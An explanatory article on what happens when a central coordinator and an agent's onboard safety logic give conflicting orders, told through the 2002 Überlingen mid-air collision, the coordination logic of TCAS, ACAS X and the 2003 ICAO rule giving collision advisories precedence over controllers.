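# When a central coordinator and an agent's own safety logic disagree

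## The coordinator, the onboard safety logic and the ways they can disagree

Late on 1 July 2002, over southern Germany, an air traffic controller instructed the crew of a Tupolev airliner to descend. Seven seconds later, their collision avoidance equipment instructed them to climb. They followed the controller and hit a Boeing that was also descending because its crew had followed their own equipment. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. The times come from the US Federal Aviation Administration's accident summary, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, lists as immediate causes that the controller noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev crew flew against the equipment's instruction.

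The equipment was TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which airliners carry. The same kind of conflict can arise wherever an agent has its own safety rules and also takes instructions from outside. An agent here is anything that acts on instructions, such as an aircraft with its crew, a car, a warehouse robot or an AI program working through a task.

A coordinator sees several agents and instructs them. Examples are a taxi dispatcher and, in current AI agent frameworks, an orchestrator, which is an AI agent that splits a task among subagents. Onboard safety logic sits inside a single agent and can block, change or replace an instruction. It may consist of rules, software or trained behaviour. Automatic emergency braking in a taxi is an example. In peer negotiation, agents agree on compatible actions by exchanging messages directly, without a coordinator deciding. For example,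 two taxi drivers who meet at a single-lane bridge might agree by radio which of them will wait.

A precedence rule sets in advance whose instruction an agent follows in a conflict. On the road, for example, a police officer's hand signal overrides the traffic light. A veto is a refusal by the onboard safety logic to carry out an instruction, without choosing another action instead, as when a bus's safety logic keeps it from pulling away with its doors open. A safe state is a condition that the agent can enter and stay in without danger, such as being parked at the kerb in the case of a taxi.

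### Where the safety comes from

Airliners rely mostly on a coordinator for their spacing. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, a NASA study (Wing, Lacher and colleagues, 2025), describes how this works under instrument flight rules. One controller is responsible for separating all such aircraft in a sector, each aircraft flies under that controller's clearance, and separation succeeds if the aircraft keep to the specified minimum distances. The controller sees the whole sector and knows where each crew intends to go. According to NASA slides comparing the modes of flight, crews on instrument flights share their intentions with the controller but not with each other.

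A controller typically works some minutes ahead, within limits that Wing and colleagues attribute to surveillance and radio technology, congested frequencies and the controller's workload. If safety depends on the controller alone, the controller is a single point of failure, which *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) defines as a component whose failure by itself can make the system unsafe. According to the FAA, on the night of the 2002 collision one controller was moving between two radar screens ten feet apart while the visual conflict alert and the telephones were disabled for maintenance.

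Without a coordinator, the agents have to space themselves. Pilots under visual flight rules already do this by looking out of the window. They exchange few intentions, and their only standard is each pilot's own judgement of staying "well clear". Under NASA's Digital Flight proposal, aircraft would instead share their positions and planned paths, and each operator's software would detect conflicts and settle who gives way. Each aircraft could respond to the neighbours that send it data without waiting for a busy controller. If one operator's software failed, the others would still have theirs, but an aircraft that stopped sending messages would drop out of the negotiation while still flying. As of July 2025, Wing and colleagues reported, no operating mode authorised automated self-separation.

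Thipphavong and Lauderdale's *Initial Analysis of Digitally Enabled Cooperative Operations in Class D Terminal Airspace* offers some evidence on whether the number of decision-makers matters. It reports nine simulations of traffic into Fort Worth Alliance airport in Texas, in which one conflict-management program served all the new digital flights, two copies divided them, or every flight had its own copy. Crowding made far more difference than the number of decision-makers. With a flight due every 20 or 10 minutes, each arrangement produced at most one loss of separation, meaning that two aircraft came closer than the minimum. With a flight due every 5 minutes, each produced between six and ten. The simulations were a mild test of peer negotiation, because no aircraft had to deal with a neighbour that used a different method, and the conventional traffic was a recording that could not give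 way.

Nobody has measured which arrangement is safer in service. Wing and colleagues observe that nobody has quantified the collision risk that remains after pilots look out for each other, or after controllers separate traffic, though the aviation community accepts both risks.

Airliners fly under a layered system in which a coordinator plans and onboard logic acts last. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, explained the reasoning in its 2003 paper on air traffic management (ATM), *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems*. Strategic planning keeps conflicts rare, separation keeps aircraft a minimum distance apart, and collision avoidance "must activate when the separation mode has been compromised". Each layer has a shorter time horizon than the one before, from hours for managing traffic flows to seconds for avoiding a collision.

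TCAS is that last layer. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, the radio units that reply with an identity and an altitude, and can detect traffic up to 40 nautical miles ahead. It uses the replies to compute the time left until the closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it gives a warning when that time drops below 48 seconds and issues a resolution advisory (RA), an order to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, at 35 seconds. The designers expected crews to reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds of a basic RA, without the controller's clearance, and to inform the controller once their workload allowed. TCAS is fast, but it works from limited information. FAA slides put the number of equipped aircraft at about 30,000 worldwide and describe TCAS as independent of both ground control and the aircraft's own navigation equipment, so it reacts to where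 aircraft are heading now, not to where their flight plans would take them.

ICAO asks that the two lower layers be "independent" and also "compatible". Independence means that neither layer needs the other to operate, although one may have information about what the other is doing. Compatibility means that the activities of one layer do not compromise those of the other, so correctly separated traffic should never set off collision avoidance. ICAO also bars anyone calculating the safety of the separation layer from counting the collision avoidance equipment towards it. Some had proposed letting aircraft fly closer together to offset the cost of the equipment, but ICAO rejected this. The layers are still not fully independent. Ground radar and TCAS interrogate the same transponder, so one faulty unit can degrade both layers at once.

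### Why two controllers are a hazard in themselves

Layers remove the single point of failure, but they leave two controllers acting on one aircraft. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, considers that a source of accidents in itself. *Engineering a Safer World* sets out her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which attributes accidents to a failure to enforce constraints on how a system behaves. This can happen when parts break, or when parts that all work as designed interact badly.

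Leveson starts from the fact that every controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the process it controls, which includes things like where the aircraft is, what mode it is in, or whether the door is shut. Two controllers have two models, which someone has to keep consistent. When the models differ, each controller can issue an order that makes sense given its own information, but the two orders together can be deadly. In the 2002 collision, she says, the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller.

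She takes from the accident researcher Leplat a distinction between overlap areas, where two controllers influence the same object, and boundary areas, where neighbouring processes meet. In an overlap area, the two controllers can easily give contradictory orders. In a study of the steel industry that Leplat cites, 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage occurred where activities overlapped, although these areas were only a small part of the total. The study covers only one industry, and the figure does not separate contradictory orders from other problems of shared workspaces, so it only suggests a pattern.

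The more common problem at a boundary is that nobody acts. At one steel plant, a broken signal between the blast furnace and the transport department went unrepaired because each department was waiting for the other to fix it. Layered systems can have both problems, since a coordinator can also come to rely on the onboard logic to catch whatever it misses.

In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), Leveson's method of hazard analysis, the analyst first asks how each order could do harm. An order could do harm if it is not given, if it is given, if it comes too early, too late or out of sequence, or if it ends too soon or lasts too long. The analyst then looks for conflicts between the orders of any two controllers that share a component or a safety constraint.

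### Three kinds of conflict

Sometimes the coordinator orders an action that the onboard logic forbids. Leveson describes a fictional but realistic missile defence system in which operators send orders to a launch station through a fire control module. The station discards any command to fire and returns an error message unless it has already received a separate command that enables firing. The error message matters as much as the refusal, because without it the operators would believe that they had launched. A refusal can also be mistaken. In one real failure that Leveson lists, a computer had not registered that the aircraft had landed and overrode the pilots' attempts to brake.

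In other cases the onboard logic orders an action that the coordinator did not plan, as when TCAS tells the crew to climb. The crew then has two orders to act and cannot carry out both. The conflict continues after the crew responds to TCAS, because the controller's information is out of date until the crew has time to report. Until then, the controller bases any instruction on an altitude that the aircraft is already leaving.

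In the third case, the coordinator orders a stop when the agent would continue. For example, a remote operator might halt a delivery robot whose sensors show a clear path, or an orchestrator might cancel a subagent's task halfway through. Here the coordinator is more cautious than the agent. If stopping is safe, an agent that obeys a mistaken order loses only time, so there is little reason for its onboard logic to override the order.

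Two of the faults in Leveson's list are particularly relevant to stop orders. The first is commands arriving in the wrong sequence. In the missile system, if the command to disable firing arrives before the enabling command it should have cancelled, the launch station can still fire after its operators have sent the command to disable it. The second is stopping too soon. In Leveson's example, a pilot climbs to avoid another aircraft, but the collision may still happen if the climb ends early. An order to stop an escape is therefore not cautious in the way an order to stop work is, though the two may use the same word.

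### When a refusal is enough

A veto resolves a conflict only if the agent is safe after refusing. Leveson's simplest example is an interlock, a device that keeps a high-energy power source off unless the door covering it is shut. Her constraint requires the power to be off whenever the door is *not closed*, rather than whenever it is open, because the controller may be unable to determine the door's position. In that case it can simply switch the power off, since off is a safe state. The interlock must also cut the power promptly when someone opens the door during operation, so it has to be able to enter the safe state as well as stay in it.

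The same condition applies to computers that shut themselves down. The lecture slides *Industrial Automation* (2017) describe processors that detect their own errors and switch their outputs to a preset state. Engineers often call these processors fail-safe, but the slides apply the term only where the plant can reach a safe state passively, without continued control.

A road vehicle can usually make itself safe by braking to a halt, after which it can stand still without making further decisions. The exceptions are places such as a level crossing or the fast lane of a motorway, where a stopped car is in more danger than a moving one. A veto by the vehicle's safety logic is therefore often enough to deal with an unsafe instruction, though it causes delay.

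An airliner cannot stop in flight to stay safe. The Hasso Plattner Institute's *Dependable Systems Course* (2014) uses a flying airplane as its example of a system for which stopping is catastrophic. Suppose that two airliners are flying level at the same altitude on crossing paths, 35 seconds from their closest approach, and that their onboard equipment can only forbid maneuvers. If it forbids a descent, the aircraft can stay level, but it remains at the other's altitude. If it also forbids level flight, the aircraft has to climb, so the equipment has in effect ordered a climb. Climbing helps only if the other aircraft does not climb too, so equipment that cannot rely on stopping has to find out what the other aircraft is going to do.

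## How two aircraft agree on an escape manoeuvre without a controller

About once a second, TCAS interrogates the transponders around it and times their replies. The *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic management organisation EUROCONTROL, explains that the delay gives the distance, and the change in distance from one second to the next gives the closing speed. A directional antenna also estimates the bearing, but not accurately enough to steer by, so TCAS issues instructions only about vertical speed.

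### From a radio reply to a warning

TCAS measures danger in seconds rather than miles. If a light aircraft and a fighter jet are both five miles away, the jet is the more urgent problem because it will arrive sooner. In 1956 John Morrel, a scientist at Bendix Aviation, proposed dividing the distance between two aircraft by the speed at which they are closing. The result, called tau, approximates the time left until their closest approach. In the units that the FAA uses in its booklet on TCAS:

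τ = 3600 × r / v

Here r is the straight-line distance in nautical miles, v is the closing speed in knots, and 3600 converts hours to seconds.

This formula gives poor protection when two aircraft close slowly. If one airliner is creeping up on another at 60 knots and is a mile away, tau is still 60 seconds. TCAS would stay silent, although a turn by either aircraft could bring them together much sooner. The equipment therefore uses a corrected version:

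τ = 3600 × (r − D²/r) / v

D is a safety distance that increases with altitude, and at cruising altitude it is 1.1 nautical miles for an RA. Once r reaches D, tau is zero, which is below every threshold, however slowly the aircraft are closing. With the correction, the slowly closing airliner triggers an RA at about 1.4 miles instead of 0.6. The correction makes almost no difference at high closing speeds.

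For an alert, tau must be short and the aircraft must be either close in altitude or on course to reach the same altitude within a set time. TCAS estimates the time to reach the same altitude by dividing the altitude difference by the vertical closing speed. Another filter suppresses RAs against aircraft that will pass well to one side. TCAS stops using this filter if either aircraft manoeuvres, because the estimate of the sideways distance is then unreliable.

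Longer warning times give more protection but also produce more unnecessary alerts. The designers settled this trade-off by altitude, with the shortest warnings near the ground:

| Own altitude | Traffic advisory (tau) | RA (tau) | D for an RA | Altitude difference that counts as close for an RA | Vertical separation the RA aims for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | none | none | none | none |
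| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 0.20 nmi | 600 ft | 300 ft |
| 2,350 ft above ground to 5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 0.35 nmi | 600 ft | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 0.55 nmi | 600 ft | 350 ft |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 0.80 nmi | 600 ft | 400 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 nmi | 700 ft | 600 ft |
| Above 42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 nmi | 800 ft | 700 ft |

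The crew first gets a traffic advisory: a voice calls "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft turns yellow on the display. The crew should look for it and prepare, but must not manoeuvre yet. Most traffic advisories lead to nothing more, but if tau (the estimated time to closest approach) keeps falling, a resolution advisory usually follows 10 to 13 seconds later.

### Choosing a direction and a strength

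For example, two airliners might be flying straight at each other at 450 knots each, with A level at 35,000 feet and B level at 35,100 feet. They are closing at 900 knots, or a quarter of a mile every second. A's crew gets a traffic advisory when the aircraft are 12.1 miles apart, about 49 seconds before they pass, and a resolution advisory (RA) at 8.9 miles, just under 36 seconds before they pass.

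TCAS first chooses the RA's sense, up or down. It projects both paths, assuming the crew takes five seconds to react, accelerates at a quarter of g and settles at 1,500 feet per minute. In either direction, A would move about 700 feet before the closest approach. A climb would take it through B's altitude and leave it about 600 feet above B. A descent would leave it about 800 feet below, so TCAS selects down. The rules also favour the sense that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude, provided it gives enough separation.

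TCAS then chooses the mildest order that achieves the target separation, which is 600 feet at this altitude. If it only forbade A to climb, A would pass just 100 feet below B. A descent at 1,500 feet per minute is enough, so A's crew hears "Descend, descend". In other encounters a milder order is often enough; for example, an aircraft climbing towards traffic well above it may only need to level off.

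If B has no TCAS and stays level, A's descent alone produces the 800 feet. If B climbs, they pass about 1,500 feet apart. But if B descends at the same rate as A, they still pass only 100 feet apart.

### One message and a tie-break

To prevent this, A's TCAS sends B a message over Mode S, a data link that lets transponders address each other individually. A is going to pass below B, so the message bars B from passing below A. B's TCAS must then choose an upward RA, but it works out the strength itself. Each aircraft repeats its message at least once a second while its RA lasts.

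Before choosing a sense, each TCAS checks whether it has received a message giving the other aircraft's choice. If it has, it takes the opposite sense; otherwise, it chooses as though the other aircraft had no TCAS. The two aircraft usually reach their thresholds at slightly different moments, so the first to reach its threshold in effect determines the sense for both.

Sometimes both aircraft choose at the same time and pick the same sense. Rounding alone could cause this. For example, A might be at 35,030 feet and B at 35,040 feet, with both transponders reporting altitude to the nearest 100 feet, as those of about a quarter of the aircraft seen by Mode S radars do. Each TCAS has its own aircraft's altitude to the foot but receives 35,000 feet for the other. Each therefore calculates that its own aircraft is higher, and both select a climb.

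The tie-break uses the 24-bit address that identifies each aircraft's transponder. The aircraft with the higher address reverses its RA, and the one with the lower address keeps its own. The address is unrelated to which aircraft could descend more easily, but both aircraft already have both addresses, so they reach the same answer without exchanging more messages. The scheme depends on every address being different. EUROCONTROL mentions rare reports of transponders programmed with the wrong address, and TCAS ignores any aircraft whose address matches its own.

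EUROCONTROL considers "coordination", the usual term for this process, potentially misleading because each aircraft only announces its intention. Neither can make a counter-offer or ask the other to take the harder manoeuvre, and a rule settles ties.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) compares the TCAS method with one in which the aircraft would pool all their sensor measurements and compute the best joint manoeuvre. Pooling could produce better manoeuvres, but it needs more communication and computation and becomes difficult when uncertainty is high. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe the TCAS method as leader and follower, with the lower-address aircraft leading. In the FAA's and EUROCONTROL's more detailed accounts, the address matters only for ties and later reversals, not for deciding which aircraft chooses first.

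Most encounters do not need this agreement. According to EUROCONTROL's monitoring figures, only one aircraft received an RA in 80 percent of cases, and both did in 16 percent. This is partly by design, as TCAS uses a shorter time threshold for an aircraft in level flight. The aircraft climbing or descending therefore tends to get its RA first, and if its crew responds promptly, the level aircraft usually needs none.

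### When a crew does not follow the plan

TCAS recalculates every second after issuing an RA. If the projected separation is too small, it can strengthen the order, for example from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute. The crew then has two and a half seconds to react instead of five. Once the aircraft are far enough apart in altitude, TCAS weakens the order to "Level off" so that they do not stray further than necessary. When the danger has passed, it announces "Clear of conflict" and the crew returns to the controller's clearance.

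TCAS can also reverse the sense if the other aircraft's movements have made the original RA ineffective. The crew then hears "Climb, climb NOW" or "Descend, descend NOW". When both aircraft have TCAS, normally only the one with the lower address may start a reversal, and only once per encounter. Without a restriction like this, the two aircraft could keep reversing at the same time. When one aircraft's TCAS starts a reversal, the other's must reverse too, so that the two RAs remain compatible.

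Coordination can fail because the Mode S message transmits what TCAS has ordered, which may not be what the crew does. If A's TCAS orders a descent and its crew climbs instead, B's TCAS has already committed B to climbing. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter to member states, warns that a crew that fails to respond restricts the choices of the other aircraft's equipment. The other aircraft may be worse protected than if it had met an aircraft with no TCAS, because it would then have been free to choose its own manoeuvre.

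Crews have a duty to follow an RA even against a controller's instruction. However, *Use of the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* (2024), a safety advisory from RASG-PA, ICAO's aviation safety group for the Americas, cites a EUROCONTROL estimate that crews fly 40 to 50 percent of RAs incorrectly. The advisory does not separate weak or late responses from manoeuvres in the opposite direction, which are much more dangerous. It recommends that Airbus operators make full use of a mode in which the autopilot can fly the RA. On other aircraft, TCAS is not connected to the autopilot, so the coordinated escape depends on each crew flying its manoeuvre by hand.

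Version 7.1 of TCAS, whose standard dates from 2008, addresses two ways in which this went wrong, one of which was a confusing order. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that the crew should climb or descend more slowly, but a study of French airspace found 15 cases in 2004 and 2005 in which crews did the opposite. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off". This order is sometimes stronger than the situation requires, so the designers relaxed the principle of least disruption to make the order clearer.

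The other was a gap in the reversal logic. Version 7.0 could fail to reverse an RA when two aircraft were both climbing or both descending and stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. This could happen if one crew followed its RA while the other followed a controller's instructions or tried to avoid the traffic by eye. EUROCONTROL counts the 2002 collision among these cases and reports eight others in European airspace over the following five years.

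Version 7.1 compares the aircraft's actual vertical speed with the RA. If the crew is not complying, the equipment bases its calculations on the aircraft's actual movement instead of the movement the RA called for. The crew that has complied then receives a reversal, because they have shown that they will respond, and the RA on the other aircraft changes to match its existing movement. The usual priority by address does not apply. The feature works only if at least ten seconds have passed since the original RA and at least four remain before the closest approach, because crews need time to respond to each order.

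Europe has required version 7.1 on all airliners since December 2015, but the United States still permits older versions on many aircraft. The new reversal logic can help when the other aircraft has an older version, or when it has no TCAS and moves in the same direction.

### Traffic that cannot take part

An aircraft without TCAS can still trigger an RA in an aircraft that has it, provided that its transponder reports its altitude. It cannot announce a manoeuvre or receive a message, so the TCAS aircraft has to project its path, with no assurance that both will not manoeuvre in the same direction. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and both crews responded. Coordination probably explains only part of the difference, since two aircraft moving apart also gain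 more separation than one moving alone.

If a transponder does not report altitude, TCAS cannot choose between a climb and a descent. It assumes that the two aircraft are at the same altitude and gives only a traffic advisory, provided its own aircraft is below 15,500 feet. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided over Brazil, and all 154 people aboard the Boeing died. Both aircraft carried TCAS, but the Embraer's transponder had stopped operating without the crew's knowledge. As a result, the Boeing's TCAS could not detect the Embraer, and the Embraer's own TCAS went into standby.

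Near the ground, descending may be more dangerous than the other aircraft. Below about 1,100 feet above the ground, TCAS stops issuing orders to descend, and below about 1,000 feet it stops issuing RAs altogether. The aircraft's own safety systems also have an order of precedence, in which warnings about terrain or wind shear take priority over TCAS. When one sounds, TCAS cancels any RA and gives only traffic advisories until ten seconds after the warning ends.

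Crews can also switch RAs off by selecting a mode that gives only traffic advisories. Other aircraft then treat theirs as if it had no TCAS. Crews may have good reason to use this mode, such as after an engine failure, but *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) describes crews choosing it, or standby, because repeated false and unnecessary alerts had reduced their trust in the system. An alert that does little harm at the time can therefore leave an aircraft unprotected in a later encounter.

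TCAS produces many unnecessary alerts because it projects paths from current movements alone. Most RAs occur when an aircraft is within 2,000 feet of the altitude where it is about to level off. The controller and crew know it will stop there, but TCAS cannot take that into account. When the aircraft is climbing fast towards another flying level just above, the projected paths meet.

### ACAS X: from written rules to a computed table

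Engineers found it hard to reduce these alerts without weakening the protection. TCAS is a large collection of if-then rules, and Katz and colleagues explain that changing any of them can affect the collision risk and alert rate in ways that are difficult to predict. The FAA began funding a replacement, ACAS X, in 2009. Its developers specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out the best advisory for each situation in advance. ACAS Xa is the version intended to replace TCAS on large aircraft.

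The method starts with a Markov decision process, which is a model of a situation that changes partly by chance and partly through someone's actions. For vertical advisories, five quantities describe the situation:

- the altitude difference between the aircraft
- the vertical speed of the TCAS or ACAS X aircraft
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft
- the previous advisory
- the time left until the aircraft are too close horizontally

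In the model, the other aircraft accelerates vertically at random and the pilot responds after a random delay. A collision carries a large penalty, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an RA carries smaller ones.

The computer then works backwards from the moment of possible collision, when the outcome is known. For each earlier situation s and each possible advisory a, it computes an expected cost:

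C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min C(s′, a′)

The first term is the immediate cost of the advisory. The sum covers every situation s′ that could come next, weighting each by its probability P, on the assumption that the system will then choose the lowest-cost advisory a′. The aircraft carries the results in a table.

Some invented numbers show how the system decides whether to alert. Suppose it assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 100 to issuing an RA. If the risk of collision is 0.5 percent without an RA and 0.1 percent with a climb RA, the expected penalty is 50 without the RA and 110 with it, so the system does not alert. If the risks rise to 3 percent and 0.2 percent, the expected penalties are 300 and 120, so the system issues the RA.

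In flight, ACAS X allows for measurement error by keeping a set of possible situations, each with a probability. It looks up each advisory's cost in every situation, averages these costs by probability, and chooses the advisory with the lowest average. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 advisories, plus "clear of conflict" for when no action is necessary.

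The computed policy may look odd at first. In a simplified example from Katz and colleagues, the best policy is to wait when both aircraft are level at almost the same altitude and still some way apart, because it may soon become clear whether the other aircraft will end up above or below. Very late in an encounter, when neither a climb nor a descent can prevent the collision, the system gives no advisory, since an RA would incur a penalty without helping.

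The table still depends on human judgement. Developers choose the costs, which need careful tuning, and the probabilities are only as accurate as the model they come from. ACAS X also adds costs during flight to account for factors the model leaves out, such as the need to avoid descending near the ground.

ACAS X uses the same kind of added penalty to coordinate with TCAS. The two systems exchange the same messages and use the same address-based rule to decide which aircraft has priority. When a message rules out one sense, ACAS X gives a very large penalty to every advisory in that sense, so the advisory with the lowest total penalty will be a compatible one. The other aircraft's TCAS can respond as it would to another TCAS.

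The short message works because opposite vertical senses always separate two aircraft. With turns, the right combination depends on the encounter. Two aircraft meeting head-on should turn in the same direction, for example each to its own right, while an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way from it. On crossing paths, the best combination is less clear. ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft that can order turns as well as climbs and descents, therefore needs a second computed table just to choose which horizontal message to send. When it meets an aircraft with TCAS, the two coordinate only vertically.

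*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X was safer than TCAS and alerted less often in simulated encounters. Experience in airline service would be a stronger test. RTCA, the American standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and the paper predicted that it would be in wide use soon afterwards.

Deployment has been much slower. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* brought ACAS X into the international standards from November 2022, and Europe approved ACAS Xa for operations in March 2025. A month later, EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly there, because some components still needed approval and it was unclear when manufacturers would have the equipment ready. In January 2026, *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* still described TCAS as the system in operation and ACAS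 X as the next generation. Katz and colleagues expect TCAS to remain in use well after ACAS X arrives, so aircraft using the two systems will have to share airspace.

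## Why collision avoidance outranks the air traffic controller

Two TCAS units can coordinate compatible manoeuvres, but the coordination fails if one crew flies the opposite way. Until 2003, international rules left room for a crew to do that when a controller's order contradicted a resolution advisory (RA). Two encounters 17 months apart exposed the problem.

On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing through a left turn near Yaizu, Japan, while a DC-10 of the same airline cruised level nearby. A conflict alert sounded at the control centre in Tokyo. According to the FAA, the controller mixed up the two flight numbers and told the 747, instead of the DC-10, to descend. Just after the 747's crew began to descend, their TCAS issued a command to climb, but they kept descending. The DC-10's crew were also descending, following a command from their own TCAS.

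The crews could see each other's aircraft, and shortly before their paths crossed, the 747's pilots dived abruptly to pass underneath. The dive seriously injured seven passengers and two cabin attendants. The two aircraft carried 677 people, according to *Case study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012).

In their report of 12 July 2002, the Japanese investigators asked ICAO to strengthen its warnings against manoeuvring opposite to an RA, and to stress that crews should follow the RA when a controller's instruction conflicts with it. Eleven days earlier, the same sequence of a controller's instruction and then a contrary RA had ended in the collision over Überlingen.

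### The last 50 seconds over Überlingen

The Tupolev was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona, and the Boeing was carrying cargo north from Bergamo to Brussels, both at 36,000 feet. The Tupolev's crew noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display more than two minutes before the collision, when it was 27 nautical miles away, and discussed its position and altitude. BFU reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders, the radio recordings and data stored in the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

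| Seconds before impact | Distance apart | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.9 nmi | Both crews get a traffic advisory |
| 43 | 8.5 nmi | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 ft |
| 36 | 7.1 nmi | The controller finishes speaking; the Tupolev's pilot starts down; TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | 5.7 nmi | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
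| 22 | 4.3 nmi | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 19 | 3.7 nmi | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew that the traffic is to their right; it is to their left |
| 13 | 2.5 nmi | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent"; the controller does not take it in |
| 8 | 1.5 nmi | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 ft |

Five people were in the Tupolev's cockpit. The commander was flying under the supervision of an instructor, who was in charge in the BFU's view. After the traffic advisory, the crew probably expected to need to take avoiding action, so an order to descend made sense to them. The instructor called for a descent before the controller had finished speaking.

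The crew had therefore already begun to descend when they received the climb RA. A copilot who had no duties on this flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second order ended the discussion, and BFU believes the two pilots took it as confirmation. The copilot objected again eight seconds before impact.

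The crew could see the Boeing, but on a dark night, with nothing else to compare it with, they could not reliably judge its altitude or direction. According to the cockpit transcript reproduced by BAAA, an archive of aircraft accidents, the navigator thought it would pass beneath them. After the controller gave the wrong direction for the traffic, the instructor searched the sky to the right but could not find it.

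The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the traffic advisory came, because the first officer had gone to the lavatory. The captain switched off the autopilot within two seconds of the RA and descended as instructed. BFU found nothing wrong with the crew's response. The descent should have taken the Boeing clear of the Tupolev, but it kept the two aircraft too close in altitude for the TCAS of the time to reverse its advisories.

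The BFU found that the controller's order came too late to preserve the required separation but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev descended beneath it. So it is too simple to say that TCAS was right and the controller wrong. At Yaizu, by contrast, the controller had addressed the wrong aircraft.

### A control centre without a margin

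The Zurich controller would have had to order the descent at least a minute earlier to keep the aircraft 1,000 feet apart. At that point the controller was at the neighbouring workstation, guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen and trying to phone the airport on a faulty backup line.

A second controller was on the night shift but had gone to rest in a lounge, too far from the control room to return quickly. No official procedure allowed this, but management had tolerated it for years. The remaining controller was doing the work of two radar controllers and part of a supervisor's job, with reduced equipment because technicians had switched the radar system to a fallback mode. Like most of the Zurich controllers BFU interviewed, this one did not fully know which functions that mode removed. One of those functions was the visual conflict alert, which BFU thinks would have drawn attention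 to the two aircraft in time.

The controller did not know that help was available from an additional system manager and a technical expert, who were on duty for the maintenance work. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw a conflict alert on their equipment and called Zurich three times before the collision. Nobody answered, probably because no one had told the controller that the main telephone system was working again.

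FlightGlobal reported in *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management. In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, commissioned by EUROCONTROL, Johnson (2004) argued that BFU had paid too little attention to how Skyguide should have assessed the risks of the maintenance beforehand. He also found that the Swiss organisations had missed chances to learn from two earlier incidents with similarities to the events before the collision.

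These failings justified reforming the control centre. They do not by themselves settle whether the controller or TCAS should have precedence, because a controller in a well-staffed centre can also issue an order without knowing that TCAS has just issued another.

### Backup or last resort

ICAO's 1997 training guidance had told pilots who received contradictory instructions that they "should follow the RA". But this was one line in an attachment to a letter, and the BFU investigators found that ICAO's main documents were less clear.

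The operating procedures described TCAS as an aid to pilots and left them "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. They did not cover cases where an RA and a controller's order arrived together. A clear warning against manoeuvring opposite to an RA appeared in a volume devoted mainly to technical specifications. The BFU thought the warning belonged in the rules of the air or the operating procedures.

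The Tupolev's flight manual put correctly carrying out controllers' instructions first and listed the response to a climb resolution advisory (RA) from TCAS as a recommendation. Elsewhere, it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an RA. Once the controller had ordered a descent and TCAS a climb, the crew could not comply with both parts of their manual. The TCAS manufacturer's guide was also inconsistent. It described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, but required pilots to follow an RA that contradicted their clearance.

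Russia's right-of-way rules may have given the Tupolev's crew another reason to descend. The Boeing was to their left, and the rules required a pilot who saw another aircraft at the same altitude to descend if it was on the left and climb if it was on the right.

The crews' training differed, as did their manuals. The Boeing's pilots had practised RAs in a simulator, and their operator's manual told them never to manoeuvre against one. The Tupolev's operator had no simulator with TCAS, so its pilots had trained in the classroom and in a parked aircraft. Neither of the two Tupolev pilots at the controls had experienced a real RA. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, and the instructor had made only four flights that year in regions where it was mandatory.

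The FAA traces the confusion to the early history of collision avoidance. Its 1978 concept for a predecessor of TCAS described the equipment as a backup that must not interfere with air traffic control. At a congressional hearing in 1992, the American pilots' union instead asked for a "last resort" that pilots would trust completely and be obliged to obey. A crew can weigh a backup's advice against the controller's, whereas a last resort overrides the controller. So some airlines taught crews to seek the controller's agreement before following an RA, while others taught them to respond at once and report afterwards.

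The BFU listed the rules, which were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory", among the systemic causes of the collision. Two competent crews could therefore each follow their training and still collide.

### The rule since 2003

On 30 August 2002, ICAO wrote to its member states asking them to ensure that national documents and airline manuals give the RA priority. BFU recommended a change to the international rules that October. ICAO's council adopted new procedures in March 2003, and they took effect on 27 November.

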